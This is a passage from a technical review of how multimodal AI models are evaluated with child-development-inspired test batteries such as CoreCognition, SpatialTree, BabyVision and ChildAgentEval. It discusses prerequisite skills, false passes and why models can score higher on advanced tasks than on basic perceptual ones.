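Inserting wrong answers lowered the scores of all 12 models on perception and spatial tasks, as expected, but raised the scores of ten of the 12 on cognitive tasks. An insertion that helps even when it is false must be changing something other than the prerequisite. The questions may have shown the models how to break the task down. Some of the wrong answers were also informative, because the researchers chose numbers close to the right ones.

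The main result still holds, because wrong answers raised the average on cognitive tasks by only 0.04, compared with 0.32 for correct ones. But since wrong answers also produced a gain, a small gain from a correct answer is weak evidence that the earlier step was at fault.

Supplying an answer can improve a model's performance even when the model does not need it. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Supplying the answer to the first problem raised average success on the second from 36.2% to 57.2% for four DeepSeek models. The instructions in the two prompts also differed, which may explain the gain. Either way, a gain from supplying an answer is not enough to show that one problem is a prerequisite for another.

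### Testing each step alone and in the whole

The tester can reduce the ambiguity by also testing the subject on each step separately. The table applies to a subject that fails the whole task without help.

| The step on its own | The whole task with the step supplied | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The step itself |
| Passes | Passes | Doing the step, or using its result, during the whole task |
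| Passes | Fails | Another step, or combining the results |
| Fails | Fails | The step and something else |

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 354 mathematics problems. A stronger model divided each problem into steps. The researchers gave six models every step except the last separately, then gave them the whole problem in three versions: alone, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and their answers. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every step it was given separately but failed the whole problem even when it had the steps and their answers. After the researchers removed problems with suspected grading errors, the range fell to 24% to 37%.

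These percentages do not apply to mathematics problems in general, because the researchers selected problems that one small model failed as a whole but could solve step by step. More seriously, they did not test the last step separately, because it combines the earlier results into the final answer and testing it would have given the answer away. A model that fails there may be unable to combine the results, or it may lack another skill that the step requires. A low IC in CADET is ambiguous for the same reason, and it could also result from a prerequisite that the researchers left out of their list.

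A tester can sometimes separate these possibilities by testing the last step on its own. If a model fails the dice task even with the correct counts in the prompt, the tester can ask it to add the same numbers without the picture. A model that gets this right can add, so its failure must come from something in the full task, such as using its own reading of the picture instead of the counts provided.

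In the mathematics study, one model solved 96 of the 354 problems unaided, 123 with the list of steps, and 140 with the steps and their answers. With the steps and wrong answers, it solved 119. More than half of the gain therefore came from the steps alone, whereas in CADET the questions alone contributed about a quarter, which suggests that the share depends on the kind of task. A list of steps from a different problem did not help (78 solved), so the benefit came from the content of the list and not just from a longer prompt.

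In an arena, a tester can supply a step by changing the scene. For the agent that forgets which wall hides the food while crossing a ramp, the tester could keep a sign lit above that wall. If the agent passes the memory and ramp tests separately, and fails the food task without the sign but passes it with the sign, it probably loses track of the wall on the way. But the sign would also help an agent without object permanence that had learned to go towards signs. To check for this, the tester can light the sign above the wrong wall and see which way the agent goes.

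## When a system passes the higher tests and fails the lower ones

Multimodal models often do well on a higher test but badly on tests of the lower skills it is supposed to require. This should not happen if the higher test requires those skills and the lower tests are fair. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. On the paper's own set of simple visual puzzles, such as following one line through a tangle, the model scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%.

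This result means that either the assumed order or one of the tests is wrong. The higher score may come from false passes, or the lower one from false failures. The higher ability may also not depend on the lower skill at all.

### CoreCognition: twelve abilities in Piaget's order

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, looked for this pattern on a large scale. Their battery, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about images and videos. It covers 12 abilities, which they assign to three of Piaget's stages:

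- Sensorimotor (birth to about two): object permanence, telling where one object ends and another begins, knowing that an object's parts stay connected, understanding positions in space, and perceptual constancy, which is knowing that a thing keeps its size and colour when it looks different.
- Concrete operational (from about seven): intuitive physics, perspective taking, sorting things into categories, and conservation, which is knowing that pouring water into a wider glass does not change the amount.
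- Formal operational (from about 11 or 12): understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use.

They report results for 230 models with up to 110 billion parameters. The number is 219 in an appendix, which excludes models that often gave unusable answers. The table compares three of the best models with people.

| | Object permanence | Perspective taking | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 92% | 92% |
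| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 97% |
| o1 | 57% | 55% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43% | 29% | 98% |

The questions have two to four options, so a guesser would get between 25% and 50% of them right. Qwen may therefore have done no better than guessing on perspective taking, although it did better than people on tool use.

Scores on seven of the nine abilities in the first two stages rose significantly less with model size than scores on the formal operational abilities did. Scores on perspective taking fell as model size increased, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are more inclined to answer from their own point of view. Models that reason at length were not significantly better than comparable models on 10 of the 12 abilities, and they were worse on perspective taking.

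These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show what the best models can do at the end of 2026. The pattern also varies more between models than the averages suggest. Of the 30 models for which Li and colleagues list separate scores, 23 score much higher on understanding intentions than on perspective taking. The other seven score much lower on intentions, including QVQ-72B, which scored 31% on intentions and 83% on perspective taking. The two groups' scores hardly overlap on either ability, which suggests that the published table may have some columns in the wrong order for those seven models. If the columns are correct, the main finding on these two abilities does not hold for almost a quarter of the listed models.

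#### The choice of stages

The size of the reversal depends on which abilities count as late. CoreCognition places tool use in a stage that begins at 11 or 12, while ConsScale's designers compared an agent that uses tools to a child of 18 months. Similarly, Li and colleagues argue that children don't fully understand other people's intentions until about 12, but they cite a study in which ten-month-old infants inferred how much someone valued a goal from the effort the person made to reach it.

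GPT-4o averages 71% on the five sensorimotor abilities, 57% on the four concrete operational ones and 87% on the three formal operational ones. If tool use and understanding intentions were counted as sensorimotor instead of formal operational, its sensorimotor average would be 76%. The only formal operational ability left would be mechanical reasoning, on which GPT-4o scores 78%, so the gap between the two groups would almost disappear. For o1, the gap would shrink from 21 percentage points to 9. The weak scores on object permanence and perspective taking would still need explaining, but they would look more like signs of uneven ability than of a reversed order.

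### One kind of evidence, two conclusions

Li and colleagues also calculated how strongly scores on different abilities correlate across models. Object permanence, spatial understanding, continuity, perspective taking, conservation and intuitive physics correlated only weakly with most later abilities. The researchers conclude that the models lack "developmental scaffolding", meaning that their later abilities do not build on the early ones as children's do.

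Li and colleagues also compared the models' scores on the 12 core abilities with their scores on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from SEED-Bench. Most of the core abilities predicted these scores well, but perspective taking and intuitive physics did not. The core abilities also did not predict scores on one benchmark, which tests chart reading. Li and colleagues take these results as support for the view that core knowledge is essential for higher-level reasoning and perception.

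These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If a correlation is evidence that one ability supports another, then object permanence apparently supports much of what the public benchmarks measure, so there is some scaffolding. If we instead discount correlations because better-trained models tend to do better at everything, then weak correlations are not good evidence that support is missing.

Both sets of correlations could arise whether or not the higher abilities depend on the lower ones. Many public benchmarks ask questions about pictures, so a model with better vision will do better on both those benchmarks and CoreCognition's early tests. Within CoreCognition, 23 of the 30 listed models scored above 90% on tool use. This leaves little variation for another ability to predict, even if tool use depends on it. Comparing models of similar overall quality would help with the first problem,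 and harder tool-use questions would help with the second.

### Paired items with reversed answers

A high score can also be a false pass. To check for this, Li and colleagues paired 45 of their questions with altered versions that look similar but have the opposite answer. They call the method concept hacking.

One question shows a bridge stretching out to sea and tests whether the model knows that the bridge only looks narrower in the distance. In the altered version, the question, viewing angle and surroundings are the same, but the bridge really does get narrower. A model that has merely learned that distant things only look smaller will give the same answer to both. GPT-4o did this, and explained that the converging lines in the altered version were an illusion.

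Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Ordinary version | Altered version | How Li and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | Core knowledge missing |
| Wrong | Wrong | Core knowledge missing |

In the third row, the model may have got the altered version right for the wrong reason. A model that treats distant things as actually smaller would answer that both bridges narrow, which is true only of the second.

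This reading is sensible when the pattern of answers is consistent, but a single pair isn't reliable evidence for it. If each question has two options, a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time and appears to have core knowledge. A model that understands perceptual constancy but misjudges the first picture is placed in the third row. The altered bridge is also harder to perceive correctly than the ordinary one, because the model has to notice that the lines converge more sharply than distance alone would explain.

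Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary versions and worse than chance on the altered ones, which is good evidence that they relied on a shortcut. Others did the reverse. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models show more of these problems rather than real progress. But they also report no straightforward relation between a model's size and how easily the altered versions misled it, so the evidence that models use shortcuts is much stronger than the evidence that larger models use them more.

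Li and colleagues plot each model's accuracy on the ordinary versions against its accuracy on the altered ones, but these two rates alone do not determine how often a model got both versions of a pair right.

### Training the lower skills: SpatialTree

A more direct way to find out whether higher abilities build on lower ones is to train a model on a lower skill and see what else changes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialTree*, did this with a battery of 27 spatial abilities in four levels:

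1. Perception, such as judging distance, size and motion.
2. Mental mapping, such as describing a scene in words or remembering its layout.
3. Mental simulation, such as reasoning about causes or planning a route.
4. Agentic competence: choosing actions for a game character, a robot gripper or a human hand.

Xiao and colleagues first tested 13 models. Abilities at the two highest levels correlated strongly with each other, while those at the perception level correlated weakly and seemed largely independent. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern, but Xiao and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that complex tasks rely on overlapping basic skills. Neither interpretation is secure, because with 13 models a correlation has to be about 0.55 before it is clearly different from zero by the usual standard, and several of these models belong to the same family.

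The training experiment is more informative. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on about 250,000 practice questions on a single perceptual skill, mixed with general data, and compared it with the same model trained on an equal amount of general data alone. The table shows the change in its scores in percentage points. "Matching" means recognising the same point in two different views.

| Higher-level ability | Distance | Matching | Size | All three |
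|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a scene | +2.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Memory | +0.1 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Causal reasoning | −1.1 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| Planning | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Carrying out a goal | +3.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 | +3.9 |
| Open exploration | −0.4 | +9.4 | −2.2 | +2.0 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gains. For example, after training only on questions about distance, the model was better at guiding a robot arm, which makes sense because the arm has to move the right distance. They describe this as strong transfer from lower to higher levels.

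Overall, though, training on single skills gave mixed results. Of the 18 changes in the first three columns, only seven are gains, and training on size lowered all six higher-level scores. Training on one skill also often harmed other skills at the perception level. Training on all three skills together worked better. It raised five of the six higher-level scores, and the overall score rose by 1.1 points. Most of these changes are small enough that a second training run might give different results.

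So lower skills can contribute to higher ones in a multimodal model, at least in some combinations, which counts against the idea that the levels are entirely separate. But this does not show that the higher tasks require the lower skills, because the model could do some of those tasks before the extra training.

### BabyVision and newer models

BabyVision tests sight with 388 questions of 22 types that need little language or general knowledge. Chen and colleagues based the questions on children's textbooks and visual development tests. Sixteen adults took the full test. The table shows some results for models from late 2025.

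| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100% | 83% | 56% | 0% |
| Connect the lines | 90% | 13% | 32% | 9% |
| Counting 3D blocks | 100% | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 68% | 68% | 19% |
| All 22 types | 94% | 50% | 34% | 14% |

Both line tasks involve following a line across other lines, but Gemini did very well on one and very badly on the other. A tester who used only one of them would get a misleading idea of Gemini's ability to follow lines.

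The comparison with children is weaker than the one with adults. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to children aged three, six, ten and twelve, with 20 children in each group, all from one school. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points worse than the six-year-olds, a difference of only four questions.

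Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They think models turn an image into something like a description before reasoning about it, and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. As evidence, they cite a small model they trained to reason through similar puzzles. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell slightly, as one would expect if that skill is the hardest to put into words.

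Models that answer by drawing did poorly, although they should do well if words were the only obstacle. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on 280 of the puzzles, adapted so that the model marked its answer on the picture. The best got 18.3%, and none solved any mazes. This does not refute the explanation, because these were different models from the ones that answered in words, and drawing a correct path requires a separate skill.

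Scores have since improved greatly. NVIDIA lists a BabyVision score of 85.7 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, when it could use the programming language Python. That is about eight points below the adults' score, so multimodal models in general can no longer be said to fail these puzzles.

When a model solves more visual puzzles with Python, it is less clear which ability improved. The model can use Python to enlarge part of an image or compare two shapes pixel by pixel, so programming can make up for weak sight. This makes no difference to someone who only wants the puzzles solved, but a tester who wants to measure sight should also run the model without Python.

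### Tests with age norms: ChildAgentEval

Other researchers have compared AI systems with children using intelligence tests. KidGym has 12 tasks inspired by the Wechsler scales. In 2025, Andreas Demetriou and colleagues compared language models with human cognitive development across age groups. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChildAgentEval, which has ten tests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. The agent takes them in a web browser and has to click and type its answers.

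Shen and colleagues tested whether an agent can behave like a child of a given age. They told each agent to act as if it were 7, 10, 13 or 16 and compared its scores with norms for that age. The table shows how many standard deviations two models scored above or below the average child.

| Model and age | Verbal | Working memory | Visual reasoning | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as 7 | +5.3 | +5.3 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
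| GPT-5.4 as 16 | +2.5 | +4.5 | −3.2 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as 7 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as 16 | +0.4 | +4.5 | −1.9 | −3.7 |

A score 5.3 standard deviations above average corresponds to 180 on the usual scale, but the original test's maximum score is 160. The figures are therefore best read as "far above" or "far below" the norm.

As the other batteries would suggest, GPT-5.4 was very strong in language and weak in visual reasoning. Its total score was 53% of the maximum when it acted as a seven-year-old and 52% when it acted as a 16-year-old, so acting younger hardly lowered its score. Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Its verbal score was 4.5 standard deviations above the norm when it acted as a ten-year-old, but close to the norm at 7 and 16. Its vocabulary can hardly have changed between runs, so the instruction to act a certain age, or something else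 about the set-up, must have affected its answers.

Some low scores may not mean that the system lacks the skill being tested. In Block Design, a test of spatial reasoning, none of the six models got more than 15% of the points at any age. When strong and weak models all do this badly, the task may be hard for reasons that have little to do with spatial reasoning. The speed tests count correct actions within a time limit, so an agent may also lose points because its server or browser is slow.

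The tests in ChildAgentEval are not ordered so that one depends on another. Children of every age take tests of language, memory, visual reasoning and speed, and a large vocabulary is not assumed to require quick clicking. The results are therefore not evidence of a reversed order of abilities, but they do show that giving a model a single mental age would be misleading.

### Four explanations of a reversed order

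#### Shortcuts on the higher tests

Some passes on the higher tests may be false, like those of the colour-following baseline on Animal-AI's tests of number. There is good evidence of false passes by multimodal models. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the images. Some questions can evidently be answered from the text alone, so a high score on MMMU partly reflects knowledge and guessing.

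The paired items in CoreCognition also provide evidence of shortcuts, but the bridge question tests perceptual constancy, an early ability. If models use shortcuts on early tests, their early abilities are even weaker than their scores suggest. Shortcuts would have to be more common on the late tests to explain the reversal. A score of 98% on tool use could come from a shortcut, but testing this would require reversed versions of the tool-use questions.

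#### Lower tests that demand something else

A system may fail a lower test because of the test's pictures, format or other demands, even though it has the ability being tested. This probably explains much of the poor performance on object permanence. One of CoreCognition's scenarios for this ability is a shell game, which requires tracking the ball as well as object permanence. An infant who looks for a toy under a cloth has object permanence but may still fail the shell game. Gemini 3 Pro lacked the tracking ability in Liu and Lee's experiments.

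Li and colleagues say they deliberately made their questions harder than those that psychologists give to young children. People got 12% of the object-permanence questions wrong, even though they know that hidden things still exist, so at least some wrong answers must have a cause other than not knowing this.

Comparing tool use with object permanence also partly means comparing still pictures with video or sequences of frames. Tool-use questions need only still pictures, while fewer than ten object-permanence questions use a single image. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern within each type of input, so the difference in input cannot explain the whole reversal. It could still explain the low scores on object permanence, because so few of those questions use a single image.

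Instructions that briefly described the concept behind each question raised average accuracy by more than 6%, which suggests that models sometimes had relevant knowledge but did not apply it. Li and colleagues regard the description as a cue that helps a model retrieve its knowledge, but it may also have made the question clearer.

This explanation works less well for BabyVision, because BabyVision is meant to measure sight. A model that cannot follow a line through a crossing has failed at the target ability, not at an extra demand. Answer format may still account for some errors, but if it were the main problem, one would expect the models to fail all types of question equally, and they did not.

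#### A human order that does not apply to machines

Children spend years handling objects before they can discuss mechanics. Language models learn mostly from text, which contains plenty of information about what tools are for but little about the fact that a cup hidden behind a box still exists. A model could therefore learn what tools are for before it learns that hidden objects still exist, which is the opposite of the order in children. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that things people find effortless are often the hardest for machines, which is now called Moravec's paradox.

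Language models tend to acquire skills in a similar order to one another, so a stable machine order is plausible. But a different order of acquisition would not show that machines can do without a skill that people need. Showing that would require a system that succeeds at tasks requiring the skill in people but fails fair tests of the skill itself. None of these batteries has matched its higher and lower tests closely enough to establish this. The gains from training on distance in SpatialTree also suggest that at least some human ideas about which skills support others apply to these models.

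#### Higher tests that never needed the lower skill

Finally, a model may have the higher ability, or at least the part of it that the test measures, without having the lower skill, because that part never depended on it. Someone who sees a picture of a nail can choose a hammer without remembering anything that went out of sight. Knowing what a hammer is for is part of knowing how to use tools, so a model that chooses the hammer on that basis is not using a shortcut.

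Tests of the same named ability can require different lower-level skills. The best competition entrant in Animal-AI passed only 9.5% of the tool-use tests, in which an agent has to move one object to reach another. GPT-4o's 97% on CoreCognition was for multiple-choice questions about pictures. An Animal-AI agent needs sight, movement and some grasp of how objects behave before it can use a tool, whereas a model needs far less to answer a question about a picture. The scores measure such different things that the same system could get both.

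This seems to be the best explanation of how the higher score on tool use in CoreCognition is possible, while the extra demands of the shell game help explain why the object permanence score is so low. For BabyVision and MMMU, the weak sight is probably real, and MMMU requires less sight than it appears to. CADET shows that higher skills can depend on lower ones in other tasks, since many failures there that looked like failures of reasoning began in earlier steps.

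### A test that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results on a set of matched tests. Suppose a video shows a tray of unfamiliar objects, one of which is the right shape for getting a ball out of a tube. In the control test, the objects stay in view, and the model must say where the useful one is. In the main test, someone first covers each object with its own identical box and doesn't move the boxes. The model also takes a simple test of object permanence with one box that never moves. The table applies to a model that did well on an earlier tool-use test and badly on a shell game.

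| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Fails even when the unfamiliar objects stay in view | A shortcut on the earlier tool-use test, such as recognising familiar tools |
| Passes the one-box test and the main test | The shell game demanded something else, such as tracking |
| Passes the control, but fails the one-box test and the main test | The earlier tool-use test never needed object permanence |
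| Passes the main test, but fails the one-box test in several formats | The human order does not apply to this model |

The model may fail the control because it can't see the unfamiliar shapes clearly. Asking it to pick the matching shape from a set of drawings would show whether it can.
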